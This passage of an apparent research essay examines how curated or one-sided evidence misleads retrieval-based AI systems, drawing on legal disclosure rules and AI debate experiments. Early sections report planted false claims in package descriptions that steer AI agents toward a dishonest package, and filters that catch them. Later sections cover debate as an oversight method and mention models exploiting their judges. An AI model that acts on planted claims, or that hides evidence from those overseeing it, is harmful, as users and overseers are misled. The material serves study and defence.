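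| Remedy | Dishonest package chosen | Choices changed between real packages |
|---|---|---|
| Present each description as its publisher's statement | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warn that such statements are unverified | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Mark the sentence as unverified and not to be used | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Delete the sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Delete both descriptions entirely | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

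Naming the source of a claim made no difference. In one reply, the model correctly noted that the documentation for a package called monoid-go described its rival as retired, but then treated the claim as established and concluded that monoid-go was "the correct choice".

The stronger label in the third row worked much better, but it sometimes backfired because the model mistook the registry's note about the dishonest sentence for an official warning about the honest package.

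The test may understate what labels can do. The false sentence misled Gemini every time, so a label that slightly weakened the sentence's effect might not have changed any of Gemini's choices. Thirteen other models chose the dishonest package in 50.7% of cases overall, ranging from none of 24 for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo. Louck and colleagues didn't test the labels on these models, but one that chooses the dishonest package only some of the time might respond to a label that had no effect on Gemini. The models also responded very differently to sources' track records, which suggests that the effect of labels depends on the model.

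### A rule about who may say what

Louck and colleagues propose that the system should act on the speaker's identity itself, without leaving the decision to the model. They call the relevant property *standing*. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not a competitor's. Formally, the system accepts a claim if

$$s = u \quad\text{or}\quad s \in \text{AUTHORITY}(p)$$

where $s$ is the speaker, $u$ is the subject of the claim, $p$ is the kind of claim, and AUTHORITY$(p)$ is the set of parties that the registry trusts to make claims of that kind. The registry could, for example, let recognised security teams issue warnings about anyone's package. Nobody has to find out whether the claim is true.

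A separate model reads each description and looks for claims about the other package. It flagged all 72 false ones and only 6 of 645 pairs of real listings. When the system deleted the offending sentence from flagged entries and asked the agent again, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had worked on two models, and changed none of 348 choices between real packages. Deletion was less effective on the thirteen other models, where 44 of 426 successful attacks still worked. Some of those models may have preferred the dishonestly described package anyway, since 28 of the 426 choices stayed the same even when the whole description was removed.

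### From software packages to candidates

These results apply only partly to news, because the planted sentences were false, whereas the partisan articles may be accurate. The effect also depended heavily on the kind of choice. When another model, gpt-oss-120b, chose products by star rating, sellers' false claims changed at most 4 of 59 choices. On a different set of shopping tasks, false claims that a rival product had been discontinued, which the model couldn't check against the listing, changed 39 of its 75 choices. Asking how a candidate voted on a particular bill is closer to choosing by star rating, while asking whether the candidate cares about affordability is closer to the discontinuation case.

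The finding about attribution probably applies to chatbots that only name their sources. In the software test, the label identified a competitor with an obvious interest in the choice, and Gemini still didn't discount what the competitor said. The name "Kalamazoo Beacon" reveals less, because whoever chose it wanted it to sound like a newspaper. Labeling a site as covering only one candidate would be more informative, and a chatbot could work that out from the site's other stories, even if it couldn't identify the owner.

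Such a label might also help voters, who could discount the answer or look elsewhere even if the model did neither. The audit and the software study did not test this. An experiment could show people the same election answer with or without a note about the site's ownership, then ask what they think of the candidates.

The rule about standing is much harder to transfer. A registry records which publisher wrote each entry, but on the web, who runs a site is often hidden. Even with perfect information about ownership, the rule would accept a campaign's praise of its own candidate and delete an independent newspaper's report on the same person, because reporters write almost entirely about other people. Louck and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, in which a registry that hasn't designated any security teams would delete true warnings about dangerous packages. For elections,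 somebody would have to decide which outlets have the authority to report on candidates.

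## Court rules for evidence chosen by the parties

American courts hear mostly from people with a stake in the outcome. They expect a lawyer to call friendly witnesses and to quote the helpful page of a contract. Several rules then deal with what the lawyer left out:

| Rule | Who can invoke it | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (Evidence Rule 106) | The opposing party, as soon as an excerpt comes in | The missing part comes in too |
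| Discovery (Civil Rules 26 and 34) | Either party, by written request | An order to produce, then penalties up to losing the case |
| Evidence that helps the accused (*Brady v. Maryland*) | Applies without a request | A new trial or sentencing |
| Candour when the other side is absent (ABA Model Rule 3.3(d)) | Applies without a request | Professional discipline for the lawyer |
| Lost electronic evidence (Civil Rule 37(e)) | The party harmed by the loss | A remedy for the harm, or worse if the loss was deliberate |
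| Half-truths to investors (Securities Rule 10b-5(b)) | Investors who lost money, or the regulator | Damages or civil penalties |

A retrieval system could copy parts of all six, but some depend on an opponent, and most chatbot conversations don't have one.

### The rest of the statement

Suppose a murder suspect tells the police that he bought the gun but sold it months before the killing, and the prosecution reads only the first half to the jury. Under Rule 106, printed in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the defence may insist that the jury also hear the second half, or "any other statement" that it would be fair to consider alongside the first. The defence may interrupt as soon as the prosecution introduces the misleading part, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *Use Rule 106 to Your Advantage*.

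Until December 2023, when one party quoted an excerpt of a statement, the hearsay rule could keep out the rest. That rule generally excludes statements from outside the courtroom when a party offers them as true. Courts disagreed about how to handle this, according to a committee summary in an agenda of the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), and some held that a party who misleads the jury with an excerpt loses the right to object to the rest. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) adopted an amendment that admits the completing statement despite a hearsay objection. The amendment also extends the right to complete a statement, which had covered only writings and recordings, to unrecorded speech, as the marked changes in DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023* show.

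Such a rule could be useful for retrieval systems, which routinely cut documents into excerpts. Passing on the text before and after each excerpt would prevent many misleading cuts, such as a figure separated from the table heading that gives its year. But it would also leave room for fewer excerpts. The default limit of 20 chunks in OpenAI's file-search tool would fit only six excerpts with a neighbouring chunk on each side.

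The rule of completeness doesn't help much with the ten drug studies, because the full reports of the five positive studies would still leave out the negative ones. The words "any other statement" might cover the negative studies if the manufacturer had presented the five as a summary of its research, but someone would have to know about them to ask for them.

### Asking for the whole file

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires each party in a civil lawsuit to disclose, without being asked, the documents it may use to support its case. The manufacturer would have to disclose the five positive studies at this stage, but not the negative ones.

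To get the manufacturer's documents, the opponent has to send a request under Rule 34 describing what it wants, such as the records of every trial of the drug. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to respond. The request can cover any relevant document in the manufacturer's possession, custody or control, unless the document is privileged or producing it would be a burden out of proportion to the case. If the manufacturer objects, it must say whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. If it refuses to produce the documents, the court can order it to. If it disobeys the order, the court can treat disputed facts as established against it or even give judgment to the opponent.

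A retrieval system could copy this by giving the model access to the whole file, or at least to an index. Even a count of the studies in the file would help, because a sceptical reader who knew there were ten would lower their estimate from 94% to 34%.

Discovery works partly because the opponent's lawyers search thousands of pages for the few that hurt the manufacturer. The judge never reads most of them. A model with access to the whole file would have to do that search itself, and might look only for what the user asked about. On the open web, it has no way to request documents, and a company that blocks crawlers from an embarrassing report has no duty to provide it.

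### Evidence a prosecutor must volunteer

At his murder trial in Maryland, John Brady admitted taking part in the crime but said his companion, Charles Boblit, had done the killing. Before the trial, Brady's lawyer had asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but held back the one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after an appeal court had upheld his conviction.

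In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution violates due process if it withholds requested evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, even if it acts in good faith. Brady got a new hearing only on his sentence. In later cases, the Court dropped the need for a request and held that evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

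Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), prosecutors have to find out what favourable evidence the police hold, so they can't evade the duty to disclose it by not looking. Judges also have to consider all the withheld items together, since several that seem minor individually may matter as a group. Someone checking a model's documents for bias would also need to consider them together, because accurate documents can mislead as a group.

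The equivalent duty for a knowledge base would require whoever loads it to include any unfavourable documents they have, even if nobody asks for them. But breaches would be hard to detect, as they are in court, where prosecutors decide for themselves which evidence is material and the defence can't complain about a document it doesn't know exists.

*Brady* also does little to control which evidence exists. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example chooses the forensic tests. *Brady* would require him to disclose results that help the defendant, but in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) the Court said the police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test.

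### When nobody is there to object

Sometimes a lawyer appears before a judge without the other side, for example to request an urgent order freezing someone's bank account. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge then depends entirely on that lawyer for the facts. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules therefore requires the lawyer to disclose "all material facts known to the lawyer" that the judge needs for an informed decision, including harmful ones. The Model Rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. Nebraska has adopted this one, as the text published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch shows.

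In an ordinary trial, a lawyer may not lie but can usually leave it to the opponent to bring up harmful facts. The duty to disclose such facts in one-sided proceedings is an exception to the lawyer's duty to advocate zealously for the client. *When Is Disclosure of 'Bad Facts' Required?* describes how a New York ethics committee therefore had to work out which proceedings count as one-sided.

Most chatbot use resembles a one-sided hearing. When a customer asks a drug manufacturer's assistant whether a drug works, the model reads what the manufacturer uploaded, and no competitor or independent researcher is there to reply, demand the rest of an excerpt or request the missing trials. Likewise, when someone uploads their own emails from a quarrel with a landlord and asks who is right, the landlord cannot reply. The person who supplied the documents may be the only one who knows what is missing,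 so a duty of candour has to fall on them.

The US government imposes a similar duty on people who aren't lawyers. Usually nobody argues against the claim at a disability benefits hearing. Since 2015, the Social Security Administration has required claimants to submit all the evidence they know of that relates to their disability, or tell the agency about it, whether or not it helps their claim. The main exceptions are for privileged material.

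A company that hosts chatbots could put this duty in its contracts. Before launching an assistant, a manufacturer would have to confirm that it had added the unfavourable studies it knew about to the knowledge base. Uploading them isn't enough, because the retriever may still pass only the positive ones to the model. A lawyer has to inform the judge, not just leave the document at the courthouse, so the system would likewise have to look for unfavourable documents as well as store them.

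The duty covers only what the supplier knows, so a manufacturer that never studied a side effect would have nothing to disclose. The duty also needs a credible penalty, such as the loss of licence that a lawyer can face for hiding facts from a judge. An anonymous uploader may lose only an account. It is hard to say who should have the duty on the open web, where thousands of publishers each contribute a page and none has any obligation to the model.

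When users supply the documents, the system can ask them what the other party would say and which documents that party would cite. A tenant has a reason to answer honestly if they want good advice, but not if they want a favorable opinion to show the landlord.

### What a gap lets the reader assume

In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should value it as if it had held the finest stones that would fit. The sceptical buyer in the theory of unraveling also assumes that whatever a seller withholds is as unfavourable to the seller as it could be. American courts have also let juries assume the worst about missing evidence. For instance, if only one party could have called a witness and didn't, the jury could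 assume the testimony would have hurt that party's case.

Digital records make this harder to apply, because organisations routinely delete emails and files for innocent reasons. Federal courts used to disagree about whether carelessness was enough for an adverse inference, which means presuming that the lost evidence was unfavourable. The 2015 revision of Rule 37(e) was meant to resolve such conflicts, according to *Amended Rule 37(e)*. The rule applies if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, and nobody can restore or replace it. The court can then order measures to cure any harm to the other side. But it can impose harsh measures, such as an adverse inference or judgment against the party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information (Allman, 2020). Allman notes that some critics have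 called the change the "end of sanctions".

The requirement of intent makes sense statistically. Suppose a manufacturer ran ten studies but can now produce only five, all positive. If it deleted the others because they were negative, the reader's estimate should fall to 34%. If a server failure destroyed five studies at random, the remaining five are a fair sample and the estimate should stay at 94%. A reader who thinks the two explanations are equally likely should estimate 56%.

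To apply such a rule, a retrieval system would need a log, which the curator can't edit, of which documents were removed from the collection, who removed them and why. The system could then show the model that the manufacturer had removed three trial reports the week before. Without a log, the model can't distinguish a deleted study from one that never took place, and that doubt protects the curator in Dye's model. Even a log wouldn't reveal a study the manufacturer never uploaded.

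### Half-truths and silence

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel, including a heavy, high-sulphur oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a rule, IMO 2020, that would sharply limit sulphur in ships' fuel. An investor, Moab Partners, sued because the company hadn't disclosed how much of its storage business depended on this oil. US regulations require companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their results, so Moab argued that the omission alone was enough for a fraud claim.

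According to Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held in April 2024 that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading. The rule covers half-truths. *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* (Baker and Dikkers, 2024) quotes the Court's definition of these as representations that "state the truth only so far as it goes" and omit critical qualifying information. The Court compared a half-truth to a child telling his parents he had dessert when he ate a whole cake, whereas saying nothing would be a pure omission.

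Moab warned that this would give companies broad immunity. According to the syllabus of *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, the U.S. Supreme Court answered that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce its own disclosure rules. But the Court didn't decide what counts as a half-truth. Law360's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Moab Partners, L.P., et al* reports that lower courts now have to work that out.

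Retrieval makes the line between silence and a half-truth even harder to draw. A manufacturer that uploads five positive studies with no description has said nothing about its other studies. If an AI assistant then tells a customer that "studies show the drug works", that sentence is a half-truth, but the assistant wrote it. In securities cases, the U.S. Supreme Court has held that only someone with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it (*Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders*, 2011), so the manufacturer could argue that it never made the statement.

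A host could close this gap by requiring uploaders to describe what their collection covers, such as "all trials of this drug completed since 2015". If the manufacturer leaves out five of those trials, the description is false, and anyone who learns of the missing trials can prove it. An uploader who writes only "selected studies" at least gives the model a reason to be suspicious.

### Whether a naive jury can still be right

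All these rules are meant to give the decision-maker more evidence, or a warning that some is missing. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, asked whether a jury could do without such help. In their model, the two parties to a civil case pay to produce statistical evidence and show the jury only some of it. The jury starts out biased and wrongly treats what it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information if both sides choose to produce evidence.

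A simplified example shows how the errors can cancel out. Suppose 70% of properly run studies of a drug come out positive, and the manufacturer and a critic each pay for studies but show the jury only those that help them. On average, the manufacturer needs to run about 1.4 studies to get a positive one, while the critic needs about 3.3 to get a negative one, so the side that is right pays less for each study it can use.

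If $p$ is the true share of positive studies, $c$ the cost of a study and $S$ the value of the case, each side should keep going until one more helpful study is worth no more than it costs. With $h$ positive and $t$ negative studies before the jury, and each side's winnings proportional to its share of them, that gives

$$\frac{S\,t}{(h+t)^2}=\frac{c}{p},\qquad \frac{S\,h}{(h+t)^2}=\frac{c}{1-p}$$

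Dividing the second equation by the first gives $h/t=p/(1-p)$. The share of positive studies among those the jury sees is therefore $p$, so a jury that takes this share at face value gets the right answer. If $p=0.7$ and the case is worth about 48 times the cost of a study, the jury sees seven positive studies and three negative ones.

If the jury is biased against the drug, as if it had already seen two negative studies, the critic needs to show only one instead of three, and the jury still ends up at 70%. If the bias is equivalent to four negative studies, the critic shows none, and the estimate falls to 65%. This is why both sides have to take part.

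The result also requires the two sides to have similar resources. If a study costs the critic twice as much as it costs the manufacturer, the jury's estimate rises to 82%. The same happens if the manufacturer has twice as much at stake, as it easily might against a patients' group. Daughety and Reinganum (2000) made a similar point with a different model in *On the Economics of Trials*. In their model, a court that treats both sides' evidence evenly can still reach a biased result because one side's evidence costs more to find.

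Another objection is that the difficulty may lie in guessing how a party chose its evidence. Even a jury that reasons well can guess wrong, and it may then do better if the judge excludes some true evidence. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this when the risk of misleading the jury, or of certain other harms, substantially outweighs the value of the evidence.

For language models, copying may be a bigger problem than either of these. In the simplified version, the truth affects the outcome only by making evidence for one side easier to find, but rewording an existing study takes the same effort whichever side it helps. If both sides give the reader many rewordings and the reader counts each as a new study, the equations give 50% however good the drug is. The language models tested in GroupQA often came close to counting this way. If only the manufacturer supplies documents,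 a reader who goes by the share of positive studies ends up at 100% after one positive study.

### An arbitrator that reads only what the parties file

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator has a better chance of meeting Froeb and Kobayashi's condition, because both sides can submit evidence. The association launched it on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). HSF Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 real awards.

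Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. Each party normally has ten business days per step. The AI and the human arbitrator consider only these submissions, so a document that neither party files has no effect on the case.

The American Arbitration Association's AI rules don't give either party a right to demand documents from the other, though its ordinary commercial rules have a section on the exchange and production of information. Suppose a contractor has an internal email admitting that the concrete was too weak, and the owner never received a copy and may not know it exists. A human arbitrator might still order the contractor to hand it over, since the AI rules let the arbitrator or the association decide what to do in situations they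 don't cover. But the schedule leaves little time for that.

A case can also become one-sided because, once the respondent has agreed to the procedure, it goes ahead even if they file nothing. The rules require parties to behave honestly, but a claimant in this position doesn't have to disclose unfavourable facts. The claimant's lawyer might have such a duty under Rule 3.3(d), because the American Bar Association treats an arbitrator in binding arbitration as a tribunal. But it is less clear that a hearing counts as one-sided under that rule when the other party could have taken part and didn't.

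The parties can comment on the AI's summaries of their submissions, but the American Arbitration Association says they don't see the AI's analysis of the main issues or its draft award. The human arbitrator can rewrite any part of the draft. A party therefore can't tell from the final award whether the AI gave a document too little weight and the arbitrator missed it. Once the final award is out, the parties can ask the arbitrator to fix only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

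The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would like to know whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. A Canadian court has already set aside an arbitral award for relying too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect such reliance if the award contained nothing obviously made up. Even a careful human reviewer can only compare the draft with the file, which doesn't include the contractor's email.

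Few parties seem to have used the system at first. By March 2026 it had not issued its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association has since opened it to commercial disputes, and advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions in 20% to 25% less time. The association gave similar figures in October 2025, before the launch, based on early testing. These figures don't measure how well the system handles an incomplete file.

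The American Arbitration Association (2026) also offers a version for one party, the Resolution Simulator, which it announced in March. The simulator applies the AI arbitrator's reasoning to that party's submissions and predicts a decision. The opponent is again absent, but here the party has a good reason to be candid. A contractor who leaves out the email about the concrete will get an overly favorable forecast and may turn down a fair settlement as a result. The incentive changes if the contractor wants to show the forecast to someone else, such as an insurer, an investor or the opposing owner. None of them could tell from the forecast alone that the email was missing.

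## Two advocates quoting from a text the judge cannot see

An opponent who has read the same documents as a curator can supply whatever the curator left out. Several experiments measure how much this helps. A judge, in the role of the reader, must answer a question about a text without reading it. Advocates who have read the text act as curators, each arguing for an answer and quoting short passages. Software marks each quotation that matches the text exactly, so the advocates can't fake one, though they can otherwise say anything they like.

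In *consultancy*, a single advocate argues for one of two answers, and that answer is wrong half the time. In *debate*, two advocates argue for opposite answers. AI safety researchers study debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but because the judge cannot see the text, it is also a test of selective disclosure.

### Judging a story from a few quotations

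In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science-fiction stories that averaged about 6,300 tokens. They chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but answered correctly with unlimited time. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as advocates and judges. In each turn of a debate, an advocate could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. A lone consultant could write and quote twice as much. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

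Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Nearly all of them started close to 50% sure, and the researchers estimated that someone with the whole story would agree with the answer key about 92.5% of the time. The average debate revealed 3.5% of the story and the average consultancy 5.8%, so judges were more accurate when two opponents chose the quotes, even though they saw less of the text.

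Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the key passage out of the consultant. An opponent can fix this only by finding the passage, and in 46% of the mistaken debates the honest advocate had failed to present important evidence. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. (There were only about two dozen mistakes of each kind, so these shares are rough.)

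When GPT-4 played the advocates, debate had no advantage over consultancy, where it argued alone. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human advocates did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one.

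### Models as advocates and judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from models on the same kind of story. Their advocate, GPT-4-Turbo, drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. Here are both studies together:

| Study | Advocates | Judges | Right with two advocates | Right with one |
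|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% |

Without any advocate, Khan's human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly and the model judges 48%. Model judges that heard only one advocate (a consultancy) did barely better than chance, while a model that read the whole story got 92.5%. More persuasive advocates made the judge more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

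In a follow-up test that comes very close to pure curation, Khan and colleagues let the advocates submit only quotations, only arguments, or both. With one advocate or two, the model judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. So commentary helped the advocates for the wrong answer more than it helped their opponents. This is encouraging for a reader who sees only genuine documents, but the researchers had kept only questions with an unambiguous answer, and a story probably contains few good quotations supporting a clearly wrong answer. A curator who can show only the five positive studies out of ten on a drug has much better material.

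In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, three of which involved an article hidden from the judge. On those three, judges did better with debate than with consultancy or on their own without the article, except that Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with debate than on its own. Every judge did best when it could read the article. On tasks with no hidden text, debate still beat consultancy but gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

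Consultancy looks worse than an ordinary assistant when the advocate is forced to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also tested advocates who argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. On the hidden-article tasks, these advocates chose the right answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with one of them than with a debate. But when the advocate had chosen wrongly, judges noticed far more often if there was an opponent. Adding an opponent therefore protects against a mistaken advocate, but makes judges somewhat less accurate when the advocate is honest and competent.

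### Results since 2025

Most of the newer experiments have no hidden text, so they test the advocates' arguments more than their choice of evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy for every type of judge. The best result, 78.5% accuracy, came from model judges that imitated particular people, in debates where the advocates knew whom the judges were imitating.

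In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single consultant made no significant difference.

Model judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (a drop that could be due to chance), and most other tests showed no comparable gain. Carro and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only when the advocates are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opponent who knows no more than the judge has little to add when nothing is hidden from the judge.

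### Why an opponent can replace scepticism

In the theory of unraveling, a reader has to assume the worst about silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between curators could replace that assumption. They found that it generally can't if the reader is unsophisticated, unless the curators' interests are sufficiently opposed. In that case, any mistake the reader is about to make would hurt one of the curators, who then has a reason to produce the evidence that corrects it.

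Of the ten drug studies, the manufacturer shows the five positive ones and a rival shows the five negative ones. A reader who takes all ten at face value arrives at 34%, as a fully informed reader would, without considering why either side chose its documents.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) studies competitors who choose which tests to run. Suppose a prosecutor's investigation incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, so the judge convicts all 60, but a defence lawyer can now order tests too. If one of her tests identifies a single guilty person for certain, the other 59 are slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, and the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor can reply with a test that clears one innocent person, which leaves 29 guilty and 29 innocent, and the judge convicts all 58. One side can always gain from another test until the judge knows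 exactly who is guilty.

This works because each side can add information but can't take away what the other has revealed. In Wu and Ye's laboratory version, reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing curators revealed more in total than one. But *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites other models in which competition reduces disclosure.

Competitors' interests can be less opposed than they seem. If two manufacturers' drugs share a side effect, neither wants to mention it. Opponents also need equal access to the evidence. Both advocates in the experiments had read the whole story, but a rival who has never seen a manufacturer's negative studies can't show them to anyone.

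There also has to be enough room to reply. Suppose the manufacturer and the rival may each show only a few studies, and the reader takes them at face value:

| Most studies each side may show | Estimate if five of ten are positive | Estimate if eight of ten are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 40% | 57% |
| 4 | 37% | 70% |
| 5 | 34% | 80% |
| 8 | 34% | 96% |

If each advocate can quote only two studies, the reader can't tell a mediocre record from an excellent one. The hospital, which needs 60%, would reject a drug that the full record supports at 96%. If each can quote three, a sceptical reader could notice that the advocate against the drug had run out of negative studies, but a naive reader would only count the studies quoted.

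Adding rounds to a debate is different from letting the debaters present more evidence. Michael's human judges made some of their mistakes by stopping too soon, but Kenton and colleagues found that three rounds were no better than one for model judges. Khan's weaker model judges got worse as debates went on.

### A judge who ignores how the evidence was chosen

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, built a model of debate around a judge with selection neglect. The advocates know the truth and can always find another piece of evidence for whichever answer they defend. Each piece adds 1 to the judge's score for a false answer and $1+\lambda$ to the score for the true one. The number $\lambda$ measures how much easier the truth is to support, and it can be negative. With one advocate on each side, the judge's log-odds after $T$ rounds are

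$$\ln\frac{\hat\mu(\text{true})}{\hat\mu(\text{false})}=\ln\frac{\Pi(\text{true})}{\Pi(\text{false})}+\lambda T$$

where $\Pi$ is the judge's belief before the debate and $\hat\mu$ the belief after it. If the judge starts out thinking that the true answer has a 10% chance and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the truth takes 22 rounds to pull ahead. If $\lambda$ is negative, the false answer eventually wins no matter how confident the judge was in the truth.

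The drug studies show how $\lambda$ can be negative. A negative study moves the odds further than a positive one, so each pair of one positive and one negative study lowers a naive reader's estimate, even if the drug works. The estimate for the excellent record therefore falls to 43% at first. It recovers only because the rival runs out of negative studies, whereas Sornwanee's advocates always have more to quote.

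In practice, how far $\lambda$ is from zero depends on the evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or a falsehood when talking to people who were unsure of an answer. This suggests that $\lambda$ is near zero for free argument. The quotations-only result suggests that $\lambda$ is clearly positive when the quotations are genuine and the text settles the question.

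Sornwanee also lets the advocates choose their sides in turn. Each mainly wants the judge to pick its answer and cares slightly about whether the judge is right. With two advocates, both defend whichever answer is easier to support. When that answer is false, the judge hears no debate, even if both advocates would rather the judge got it right.

With three advocates, any two outweigh the third, so it no longer matters which answer is easier to support. All three tell the truth if they slightly prefer the judge to be right and lie if they slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. These results assume that the advocates predict one another perfectly. A system can avoid the problem by assigning each advocate a side, as the hidden-text experiments did.

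### Adding an opponent to a retrieval system

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Some RAG designs already include a debate. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) gives each retrieved document its own agent, and the agents revise their answers over several rounds. This can help when the documents conflict. But if a curator's articles fill all five places, the agents will probably all start on the same side.

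The design in *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025) has a better chance against a curator. One agent argues that the retrieved documents are sufficient, while a challenger argues that they aren't and proposes new searches. The challenger could search for trials in which the drug failed, and it might find them on the open web. But if the knowledge base contains only the manufacturer's five positive studies, it would find the same five. It could still point out that none of them are negative, which might make the judge more suspicious.

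The best opponent would be someone with a stake in the outcome and their own documents, such as a competitor or a patients' group. A manufacturer has little reason to invite one into its own assistant, so a second model would usually have to act as the opponent.

The computation required needn't rule this out. A three-round debate takes six advocate turns and a verdict, and drafting 16 versions of each turn, as Khan and colleagues did, brings the number of drafts to 96. Since Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from extra rounds or from choosing among several drafts, one turn per advocate and a verdict may work nearly as well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses an even simpler setup, a critic with no assigned side, and reports that training with this critic made a model less likely to exploit its judge's weaknesses, though that is a different task from finding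 missing documents.

When a file is short, the system should skip the debate and give the judge the full text. A story of 6,300 tokens would fit within the 16,000 tokens that OpenAI's file-search tool passes on by default, and judges in Kenton's experiments did best with the full article. An opposing advocate is more useful when the collection is too large for the judge to read, but that advocate has to search for documents the judge hasn't seen.

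Two copies of the same model are likely to think of similar queries and overlook similar documents. They may also share a mistaken belief, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If both copies believe that the drug works, the judge will probably hear a better case for it than against it. Carro and colleagues saw a related problem in panels of identical judges, where a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. In mixed panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often.

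Letting the advocates cooperate wouldn't solve this. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that a weak judge does better if two stronger advisers first try to agree, provided the advisers' confidence roughly matches their accuracy. But two copies of a model misled by the same one-sided collection could agree immediately and be wrong.

Using models from different developers should reduce the overlap, but the hidden-text experiments can't show by how much. Khan and colleagues had different models debate each other, but only to rank their persuasiveness, and every advocate had the complete story. A more direct test would remove some pages from the story before the advocates read it, then compare how often pairs of identical models and pairs of different models notice that something is missing.

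## Retrieving a balanced set of documents

An opposing advocate helps only if it finds documents that the judge hasn't seen. A retrieval system can try to find them without a debate by changing how it selects the few documents that fit in the context window. Ordinary retrieval often misses part of a dispute even when nobody interferes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) cites one benchmark in which the retrieved documents covered every perspective in only 40% of cases.

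### Searching for and against

The simplest method is to search twice, once for each side. To collect the GroupQA documents, Naphade used software to turn a question such as "Do vaccines cause autism?" into two statements, "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism", and took the top ten web results for each. Searching for a claim also brings up pages that refute it, so two models then labelled the side each page took. Naphade dropped 313 of the 1,948 questions because this procedure didn't produce a usable page for each side, but a system answering a waiting user can't drop the question.

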